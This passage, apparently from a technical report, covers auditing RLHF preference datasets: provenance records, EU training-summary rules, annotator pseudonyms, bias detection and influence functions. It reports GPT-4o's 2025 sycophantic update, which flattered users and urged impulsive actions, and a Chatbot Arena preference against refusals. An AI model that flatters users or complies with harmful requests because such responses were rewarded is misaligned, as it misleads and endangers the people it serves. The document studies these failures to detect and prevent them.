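Companies also lose track of where their models go. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that companies in an AI supply chain seldom know of anyone more than one step away from them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that erases personal data to notify everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that shared data with a university can notify the university, but it can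 notify the university's own partners only if the university also kept a list of who received the data.

### What developers disclose

Some of the fullest public records come from Ai2, a research institute that releases the data and code behind its Tülu and OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on OLMo 2, explains that Ai2 built its comparisons from the responses of a pool of 20 models and early versions of OLMo 2 itself. A date-stamped version of GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and Ai2 chose the rejected one at random from the rest. Because of that random choice, an auditor can't reproduce the comparisons from the description alone and also needs the released files.

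Ai2 used a different set of prompts for each model size. According to *OLMo-Detect*, there were 378,300 prompts for the model with 1 billion parameters, 366,700 for the 7-billion model, 377,700 for the 13-billion and 377,900 for the 32-billion. The 7-billion set leaves out a group of instruction-following prompts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. If someone who wrote one of those prompts asked which models' preference training had used it, the answer could be every model except the 7-billion.

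Later uses of the comparisons also differ by model size. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, Ai2 copied the value function from a reward model trained on the comparisons, which is a further use of them. Ai2 ran RLVR three times for the 13-billion model and made a fresh copy each time, so the comparisons entered that model's training once through DPO and three more times through the value function. For the other two sizes, Ai2 used GRPO without a reward model.

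A complete record would also include unreleased models. Ai2 tried five learning rates for DPO, and up to four random seeds once it had settled on a configuration. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 tested mixtures with and without particular sources for the earlier Tülu 3 models, which produced more models trained on the same comparisons. If Ai2 kept the checkpoints, a deletion request could extend to them.

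Comparisons also pass from one generation of models to the next. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 drew prompts partly from the preference set for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A GPT model judged some of the new pairs. Others came from a heuristic called delta learning, which labels a stronger model's response as better than a weaker one's, so their records would have to list a rule as the annotator. People still wrote some of the prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe, reproduces a breakdown in which 30,248 of about 150,000 pairs come from WildChat, a dataset of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

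These records describe datasets much better than they describe people or content. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used the 378,301 pairs from the smallest OLMo 2 model to train other models. It found that no source in the mixture was labeled "safety", although some pairs reused safety prompts. An auditor who searched the source labels for comparisons that might affect refusals would have missed those pairs. Ai2 also had no obvious way to know about the new models except by reading the paper.

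Dataset counts can differ even across open records. The OLMo 2 paper gives 939,104 prompts for the supervised fine-tuning data of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but *OLMo-Detect* counted 939,344 in the released file. The difference of 240 is exactly the size of a subset called "Hardcoded". Perhaps someone counted the prompts before adding that subset, though *OLMo-Detect* does not give a cause. Counts also differ slightly between model generations. A set of synthetic mathematics problems has 149,960 rows in the OLMo 2 data and 149,958 in Olmo 3's, and a set of algebra problems went from 20,000 to 19,999.

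These discrepancies have no visible effect on the models, but they would matter to someone checking a deletion. If 200 comparisons had to be deleted and a file is 198 rows shorter, the person checking can't tell from the row count whether two of those comparisons remain or whether all 200 were deleted and two unrelated rows were added. A hash for each file and each row would distinguish the two cases.

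Closed laboratories publish far less. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mentions data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions information provided by users and human trainers. Neither card gives the number of comparisons or the instructions annotators saw, and an annotator could not use either one to find out which models were trained on a particular dataset.

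### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this duty to all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers comparisons. The notice also lists people's data-protection rights among the summary's purposes.

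The template has no section for preference data. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide to the form, places AI feedback through reinforcement learning under synthetic data, and datasets labelled by people whom the provider commissioned under "other sources". Together with the Commission's notice, that gives roughly the following:

| Origin of the comparisons | Section of the template | What the provider publishes |
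|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Public datasets | The names of large datasets |
| Dataset from a third party, without a commercial licence from rightsholders | Private datasets | The name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Users of its own products | User data | "Minimal information" about what it collected |
| AI annotator | Synthetic data | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise a description of the model |
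| Annotators it commissioned | Other sources | A description in prose |

Where comparisons are listed can therefore depend on the contract. Comparisons that a vendor collects and later supplies to the company may belong under private datasets, while those the company commissions belong under other sources. When the AI annotator is the provider's own model, the template's section on synthetic data may call for a general description of that model's training data, which could reveal earlier human comparisons used to train it.

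The annotator could not learn from any of this whether the 200 comparisons were used to train a particular model. Companies filling in the template give the amount of data for each modality, such as text or images, only as one of three very broad ranges, and they do not have to give the exact mixture of sources. A company that modifies somebody else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model, so a reader has to go from one summary to the next to find the rest.

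Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

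The EU amended the AI Act in the meantime. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes them as keeping the law's main provisions. The Council gave its final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Philip Haynes's November 2026 commentary for ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*, describes delays to some requirements, simpler obligations for smaller organisations and new bans on harmful uses. The training summary is not among the changes he describes, so that duty appears to stand.

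A separate proposal on data law may matter more to annotators. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The proposal is not yet law.

For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, Article 10 of the AI Act sets separate rules on how providers govern their data. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, read these as duties about the dataset itself, so unlearning in the model can't fix a breach. They would like lawmakers or courts to confirm that reading. If it is right, a provider that loses track of where its comparisons came from can't correct this later by editing the weights.

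### The record is itself personal data

A record detailed enough for the company to answer the request is also a file on the annotator. It contains 200 of one person's judgements, perhaps including some about religion or abortion, along with the time of each and a link to a survey profile. The GDPR still applies if the company replaces the name with a code, as long as it can connect the code to the person.

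The choice of code matters. If the company simply hashes each annotator's email address, anyone who obtains the file can hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. A keyed pseudonym prevents this:

$$\text{pseudonym} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{project} \,\|\, \text{worker ID})$$

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key $K$ into a hash, and the two bars mean that the project's name is joined to the worker's ID. Without the key, an outsider cannot test guesses about the ID. Including the project gives the same person a different pseudonym in each dataset, so someone who obtains two datasets cannot use the pseudonyms to link that person's records. When a request arrives, whoever holds the key can recompute all the person's pseudonyms and search for them. The hashes of individual rows also need a key, or anyone who knows the text of a comparison could check whether it was in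 the data.

Pseudonyms do not hide what people write. A colleague might recognise the annotator by reading the question about a father with dementia alongside a few others under the same pseudonym, so the company also has to limit who can see each kind of record. A training program needs the prompts, responses, labels and comparison IDs. Someone checking for careless work needs the pseudonyms but not the names, and the person who handles deletion requests needs the key but has little reason to read the comparisons. The company can store the comparisons, pseudonyms and key separately and log each use of the key.

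It is harder to decide how long to keep the key. If a company destroyed its key once a withdrawal period like PRISM's 14 days had passed, a later leak would expose less, but the company could no longer find the 200 comparisons for an annotator who asked the following year. The GDPR gives reasons for both destroying and keeping the key, since it requires organisations to keep identifiable data no longer than they need it and to be able to show that they comply.

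Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation is not obliged to keep extra information solely to identify someone. Grasshoff and colleagues describe this as a prohibition, but the wording is milder. A company may keep a key for future requests if it has a lawful basis, but one that would rather not can cite the article as a reason to delete the key. Grasshoff and colleagues warn of a similar loophole for models, where a company could refuse requests by arguing that it cannot identify anybody in the weights.

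A company can ease the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The links from comparisons to training runs identify nobody once the company has erased the text and the link to the annotator, so it can keep them for as long as it needs to audit the models. The link from the annotator to the comparisons is sensitive. The company might keep it while it uses or distributes a model trained on those comparisons, but that could be many years, and for released weights the period has no clear end.

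When the company deletes an annotator's comparisons, it can erase the rows and the link to the annotator but keep the comparison IDs. *Unlearning at Scale* allows for this in its training log, where the IDs stay as placeholders after the data is deleted. If an old backup later restores the rows, the company can recognise them by their IDs and remove them again. It could also give the annotator the list of IDs as a receipt, so they could ask about the comparisons later without the company keeping their name.

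## Inspecting a preference dataset for errors and unintended preferences

With good records, the company can find the annotator's 200 comparisons and every model trained on them, but it still does not know whether the labels are sound or what kind of response they reward. An auditor can learn a good deal about both from the comparisons, without running any model trained on them. The quickest checks, for duplicates and empty rows, come first because such rows distort every later count.

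### Duplicates and benchmark contamination

Preference files often contain rows that nobody meant to train on. *SP^2DPO* (2026) started from a file of 61,135 comparisons and removed 11 with a repeated prompt ID and 101 with an empty field. In 26 of the 101, the preferred response was empty and the rejected one was not, so training on them would have rewarded empty responses.

Removing duplicates by prompt ID works for a file with one comparison per prompt. In Community Alignment, where at least ten people judged some prompts, it would discard at least nine of every ten judgements on those prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a stricter rule and discards a record only if the conversation, the preferred response and the rejected response all match another record's. If two annotators made opposite choices about the same pair, both records stay in the file. To find these disagreements, an auditor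 has to search for records with the same conversation but the two responses swapped.

Contamination means that the training data contains test questions, which can inflate a model's score on the test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* removes any comparison that shares a 13-gram, a run of 13 consecutive words or word pieces, with a benchmark prompt. A further search with a different window found more matches, but a language model judged all of them to be false alarms. Exact searches can miss paraphrased questions.

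A preference dataset may include benchmark prompts by design. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback, takes prompts from six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer who trains a model on UltraFeedback and then reports its TruthfulQA score may be testing the model on prompts it was trained on.

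### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators may label the same pair of responses differently because one of them made a mistake or because they have different preferences. A low agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of bad work. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, two annotators picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even if both are careful.

In HH-RLHF, contradictions are harder to find because they may lie between similar prompts instead of identical ones. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for them as follows:

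1. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and find the 15 most similar comparisons.
2. Show a language model the conversation and both responses, and record the probability it gives to the annotator's choice.
3. Repeat this 15 times, each time putting one of the similar comparisons and its label first as an example.
4. Average the changes in log-probability, and flag comparisons whose average is unusually high or low for their neighbourhood.
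5. Pair each flagged comparison with the neighbour that lowered the probability most, and ask a stronger language model whether either label is the wrong way round.

Scoring all 160,800 training comparisons took 9.7 hours of GPU time. The stronger model confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among the flagged comparisons as among random ones. On HelpSteer2, where people rate responses from 0 to 4, the team used a variant that pairs a suspicious top-rated response with a similar low-rated one. The stronger model found a contradiction in 18 of 70 such pairs, against 4 of 70 in a control group. Some responses with full marks contained invented citations or wrong dates.

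"Confirmed" here means another language model's judgment agreed. A wrong date is easy to settle, but a label from an annotator who sincerely preferred the more direct answer about a father with dementia might also look like an error. A developer who automatically flips such labels replaces a minority's view with the model's judgment. Influence functions can also find mislabelled comparisons, but they require a trained model.

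### Patterns tied to one annotator or vendor

If the records link comparisons to annotators, an auditor can ask whether a preference belongs to the whole group or to a few people. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, do this for Community Alignment with a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly response A shows some feature than response B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths. Each annotator has their own coefficient $\beta_a$, while $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ account for any general preference for response A and for length, respectively. The spread of $\beta_a$ across annotators measures how much they differ.

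Annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. An estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effect of mentioning environmental sustainability on annotators' preferences varied with their countries and politics.

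The same regression works for vendors if the auditor replaces the annotator's ID with the vendor's. Differences between vendors may not reflect their workers' own preferences, because vendors often receive different prompts and instructions. If only vendor B's workers were told to prefer shorter responses, for example, they will appear to like brevity. The auditor can control for the prompts by comparing vendors only on those that both received, then check the recorded instructions to see whether they explain any remaining difference.

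One annotator's data rarely supports a firm conclusion. If a feature distinguishes the responses in 15% of an annotator's 200 comparisons, the auditor has only 30 relevant choices, and the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points. Checking 100 annotators for 32 features requires 3,200 tests, of which about 160 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

### Turning comparisons into readable statements

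The checks so far require the auditor to know what to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead has a language model propose the preferences. Constitutional AI produces labels from written principles, and this method works backwards from labels to principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe five steps:

1. Show a language model one comparison with its label, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for the other comparisons.
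2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group at random.
4. Ask a model which response each principle favours in each comparison, or whether it is irrelevant, and count how often the answer matches the real label.
5. Discard principles that do not help predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. Rank the others by correct minus incorrect predictions and keep the top few as a "constitution".

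To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues had a language model use it to label comparisons that were not used to write it. Models often agree with human annotators even without a constitution, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the constitution helped. They therefore also reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, and used half to write the constitution and half to test it. The model matched 61% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 34% without it. When they left out steps 4 and 5, the constitutions did no better than chance on reversed labels, even though a language model had proposed every principle as an explanation.

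They then used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 comparisons and tested a selection of them on about 13,000. The principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the relevant labels in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. Preferring a numbered list matched 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM, and preferring neutrality over information matched 41% and 58%.

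A 57% match is weak but unlikely to be chance, since the length principle applied to nearly 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Training could also amplify this preference. If two responses differed only in this respect and started with equal probability, the ideal policy at $\beta$ = 0.1 would turn a 57–43 split in the data into about 94–6 in its outputs.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* starts from the differences between responses instead of from explanations of individual choices:

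1. Convert both responses into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed list. Here the list has 32 features, and about four are active for each pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses.
4. Have another model mark which response fits the description better in 300 further pairs. Keep the description only if the marks correlate reliably with the feature.
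5. Fit a logistic regression to see whether the feature predicts the annotators' labels, holding length constant.

Only step 5 uses the labels, so a developer can run the first four steps before paying annotators and learn which preferences the dataset could measure. For example, if both responses in every pair recommend luxury hotels, the labels can't reveal a preference for cheap ones, however many annotators there are. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as luxury or budget recommendations.

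Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same data. Across the datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward models. The gap was small on Chatbot Arena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). An auditor who read only the statements about HH-RLHF would miss most of the preferences reflected in its labels.

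Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had a language model explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, then reduced its 4,469 distinct reasons to 21 categories. They told 50 people which response had won and asked them to pick the reason from six options. Over 70% of the answers matched the model's reason. This shows that people find the reasons convincing, but because they already knew the winner, it does not show that the reasons predict choices.

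### Preferences nobody intended

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets. The changes below are in percentage points and hold length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | What a model might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | To comply with harmful requests |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | To format everything heavily |
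| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | To sound confident when it isn't |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | To avoid the subject even when it matters |

The Chatbot Arena result on refusals is the most worrying. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. When Movva and colleagues ran both their method and Inverse Constitutional AI, none of the latter's principles captured this preference. They also compared each method's top ten statements on each of five datasets. 43 of the 50 statements from their method were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles tended to be broader, so an auditor may want to use both methods.

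The sustainability result shows why someone still has to read the examples. They suggest that the annotators disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked about something else. Without the examples, the result could be mistaken for a dislike of environmentalism, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

Datasets can also contradict each other. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's users voted against refusals. A developer who combines these datasets trains the model on both preferences without choosing between them.

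Sometimes the rule used to process the data creates a preference. UltraFeedback scores responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a widely used version keeps only a winner and a loser. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that this version has to favour either helpfulness or safety when the two conflict. An auditor tracing such a preference should check the conversion code as well as the annotators.

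These methods find common patterns and can easily miss rare ones. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI drops principles that apply to less than 10% of the data, and 32 features cannot describe every topic. Neither method is likely to reveal that three comparisons determine how a model talks about visiting a parent with dementia.

### Errors found after training

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 82,000 comparisons from seven public sources. After training on it, the team found that about 5,000 prompts may have overlapped with RewardBench, a test of reward models on which one of their models held first place in October 2024. They released a cleaned version and retrained their models. However, other researchers had already adopted the original data, and the new version did not fix models trained on the old one.

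Argilla, an outside company that makes annotation software, found a different problem in the UltraFeedback dataset by reading examples. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes how GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response before scoring it. Argilla sorted the preferred responses by score and noticed that some with the top score of 10 were poor and had highly negative critiques. It first identified hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the search to about 2,000 problematic examples. The same mismatch appeared in the preference data for Zephyr, an open chatbot.

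Argilla reported the bug and told the Zephyr team. While work on a correction continued, Argilla built new preference labels from the separate scores for each quality and used them to train its own model, Notus. The written critiques made the error visible, and a file with only the winning and losing responses would have given a reader much less evidence of it.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

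OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. An update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI had included an additional reward signal in the update's reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each rating applies to a single response instead of comparing responses, but it rewards whatever users like in much the same way as a comparison does. OpenAI considered the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But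 users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI was researching problems related to sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy itself. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so this one partly measured success with the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly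 off", but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

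OpenAI does not say why it rolled back the update instead of repairing it, but its account suggests a reason. Days later it still had only an "early assessment" of the cause, and several changes might have contributed. Retraining without the thumbs data would have taken time and might not have worked. OpenAI already knew how the earlier model behaved and could restore it without identifying what had gone wrong. Rollback can also be a way to delete data. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its review process and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

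### What the data favours and what the model learns

Inspecting the thumbs data might have shown that users liked agreement, but not whether the finished model would flatter them. Suppose a flattering response gains 0.5 points from the thumbs signal and loses 0.3 from the primary one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 30% and the primary one 70%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.06 points. With weights of 40% and 60%, flattery raises it by 0.02. The policy therefore learns to avoid flattery in the first case and to use it in the second, even though the data is the same.

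Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that most strongly showed a preference against refusals, then trained a new reward model. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the original model scored 8.9% and the new one scored 46.2%, so the original had evidently learned the preference. The new model's other abilities did not measurably suffer.

Song and colleagues found the opposite with mislabelled comparisons. During DPO on HH-RLHF, the policy ranked the annotator's choice higher in 71% of the clean comparisons but only 41% of those confirmed as mislabelled. It had learned to rank the other response higher in most of the mislabelled comparisons, probably because many similar comparisons in the data favoured that kind of response. An auditor who counted the labelling errors in the dataset would have overestimated how many the model repeated.

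The auditor also has to examine the model to find out what it learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features that people can often describe in words, such as ethical considerations or technical content. An auditor can read the learned weights and compare them with the preferences that seemed to be in the dataset. The weights show what the reward model rewards, but a policy trained against it may still learn something else.

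## Tracing a model's behaviour to particular comparisons

An auditor who finds an unwanted behaviour in a model, such as flattery, will want to know which comparisons produced it. The direct test is to train the model again without one comparison and see what changes. Testing every comparison in a dataset of 300,000 this way takes 300,001 training runs, one on the full dataset and one without each comparison. Data attribution methods estimate the results of those runs from the existing model. The best-known method, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics.

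### The influence function for a reward model

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply the method to reward models. The derivation begins by giving comparison $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss and finding the weights that would then be best:

$$\phi_i(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell_k(\phi) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\phi)$$

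Here $\ell_k$ is the reward-model loss on comparison $k$, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ changes nothing, while setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes comparison $i$ from the sum, which is the same as deleting it.

At the minimum of a smooth loss the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon$ = 0, gives:

$$H\,\frac{d\phi_i}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\phi_i}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

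$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures, with an entry for every pair of weights. Here it is averaged over the whole training set instead of one batch. The comparison's own gradient, $\nabla \ell_i$, pushes on the weights, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move in response. They move a long way where the loss is flat, but only a short way where it is steeply curved, because there the other comparisons soon balance the push.

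The last step is to choose a target $f$, which can be any number that depends smoothly on the weights, and multiply by its gradient:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

This is the influence of comparison $i$ on $f$. Deleting the comparison should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$.

The influence estimate can be checked on the reward model with one weight, $w$ = 0.847, where 70 of 100 comparisons favoured the longer response. For one of those 70 comparisons, the gradient is −0.3 and the Hessian is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the target is $w$ itself, the influence is 0.3/0.21, or 1.43, so deleting the comparison should lower the weight by 1.43/100, or 0.0143. Refitting the model without it lowers the weight by 0.0144.

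Scores for several comparisons can be added. For the annotator whose 200 comparisons all favoured length, in a dataset split 70,000 to 30,000, the summed scores predict a fall of 0.00286, and refitting without those comparisons gives the same figure.

The estimate is much worse when data is scarce. With three comparisons split two to one, the formula gives a fall of 0.5 in the weight when one of the two that agree is removed, but the true fall is 0.69. When the dissenting comparison is removed instead, the formula gives a rise of 1, but the weight no longer has a finite best value. The influence function is therefore least reliable for rare preferences, such as those about visiting a parent with dementia, where one annotator can matter most.

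The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and that training reached its minimum. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an early application to preference data, defend the method on the ground that the losses for reward models and DPO are convex. These losses are convex in the score difference but not in a neural network's weights, so for a real model the formula is an approximation whose error nobody knows in advance.

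### The choice of validation set

The target is usually the loss on a validation set, a small collection of comparisons that the auditor trusts. A positive score then means that the training comparison raises this loss, so the auditor counts it as harmful.

Suppose the validation set for the one-weight model holds a single comparison, in which an expert preferred the shorter response. Each of the 70 comparisons that favour the longer response then scores +1.0. If the expert had preferred the longer response, each would score −0.43 and count as helpful, even though the reward model and the training data would be the same.

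A ranking of "harmful" comparisons is therefore only as good as someone's choice of what the model should have learned. To explain a behaviour instead of judging quality, an auditor can follow Li and colleagues, who made each validation pair from the model's responses to a prompt before and after a training stage. The scores then estimate how much each comparison helped move the model from the old response to the new one.

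### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, in this case 42 million. Even for these added weights, the Hessian would have 1.8 quadrillion entries and take up about seven petabytes.

Influence calculations can avoid building the Hessian by using DataInf, which replaces its inverse with an average of the inverses of simple matrices, one for each training comparison. Each of these inverses follows directly from one gradient, so the calculation needs only dot products, which multiply the matching entries of two gradients and add up the results.

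Storing the gradients is the next obstacle, since each takes 160 megabytes. Min and colleagues compress them in three steps:

1. Shuffle the gradient's 42 million entries, using the same order for every comparison.
2. Multiply each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random beforehand and also the same for every comparison.
3. Cut the list into 65,536 equal bins and add up the entries in each.

Because the signs are random, the errors from mixing entries tend to cancel, so dot products stay nearly the same. Each compressed gradient takes 256 kilobytes, which reduces the storage for 100,000 comparisons from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes.

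Compressing that many gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. Without compression, DataInf took 28.8 hours because it could not store the full gradients and had to recompute them. With the compressed gradients on disk, an auditor can ask about length, then flattery, then refusals, and each new question requires little computation beyond processing a new validation set.

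The compression does little harm. In the length experiment, the AUC was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without it. The accuracy lost by using DataInf is unknown, because measuring it would require the exact calculation, which is infeasible for a model of this size.

A cruder shortcut, gradient similarity, omits the Hessian and scores a comparison by the dot product of its gradient with the validation set's gradient. The score shows whether the comparison and the validation set push the weights in the same direction, but it ignores how strongly the rest of the data constrains that change.

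### A test with planted biases

Min and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to find bad labels by deliberately corrupting some. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and marked the longer response as preferred in a random fifth of them, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. In a second experiment, they used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate responses for sycophancy, and reversed 4.17% of labels to favour slightly more sycophantic responses.

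The validation set for length, called Concise, had 2,629 comparisons in which the annotator had preferred the shorter response. The set for sycophancy had 171 in which the annotator had preferred the less sycophantic one. Influence scores separated planted errors from other comparisons with an AUC of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of four simpler scores, based on the reward model's confidence, reached 0.616 and 0.585. Influence scores also detected more of the planted errors than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same false-alarm rate, and they worked nearly as well with only about 50 to 100 validation comparisons.

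An unsuitable validation set makes the results much worse. The AUC for length fell to 0.620 with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and whose responses come from a newer model. With a set in which annotators had preferred the longer response, the AUC was 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the ranking was nearly reversed, as the one-weight example would suggest.

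An AUC of 0.8 is also less useful for deletion than it may sound. To catch 80% of the planted length errors, the detector had to flag about a third of the unaltered comparisons. Roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons, or one in seven, were therefore planted errors. For sycophancy, the detector flagged more than half the dataset, and one in 16 of those comparisons was a planted error.

Min and colleagues then swapped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons and retrained. Swapping 9.84% of the dataset raised accuracy on the Concise set from 50% to 64%, above the 59% of a model trained on the original labels, but accuracy on the set that favoured longer responses fell from 45% to 38%. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy went from 47% to 49%, no better than guessing, so the swaps seem mostly to have moved the reward model towards shorter responses. For sycophancy,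 the same calculation gives a more encouraging rise from 64% to 70%, but it rests on only 321 comparisons.

### What deleting the flagged comparisons would cost

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues also scored the original HH-RLHF labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 highest-scoring comparisons and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels.

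| Comparisons judged | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 highest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 highest scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

If the company deleted all 100 comparisons flagged for length, it would remove 47 wrong labels and 38 correct ones, or about 0.8 correct labels for each wrong one. Deleting comparisons at random would remove 5.3 correct labels for each wrong one. Swapping the 100 labels would be a poor alternative, since it would correct 47 and spoil 38. If people first reviewed the 100 comparisons, which is not much work, the company could keep all 38 correct labels.

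However, deleting them would leave most of the wrong labels in the dataset. If the random sample is typical, about 1,950 of the 15,000 labels are wrong, and this deletion would remove about 2% of those. Deleting further down the list would remove more wrong labels, but probably fewer per deletion.

The loss of the 38 correct labels is also systematic, because they scored highly for conflicting with a validation set that favours short responses. They probably include cases where the annotator had a good reason to prefer a longer response. Some of the "wrong" labels may be differences of taste.

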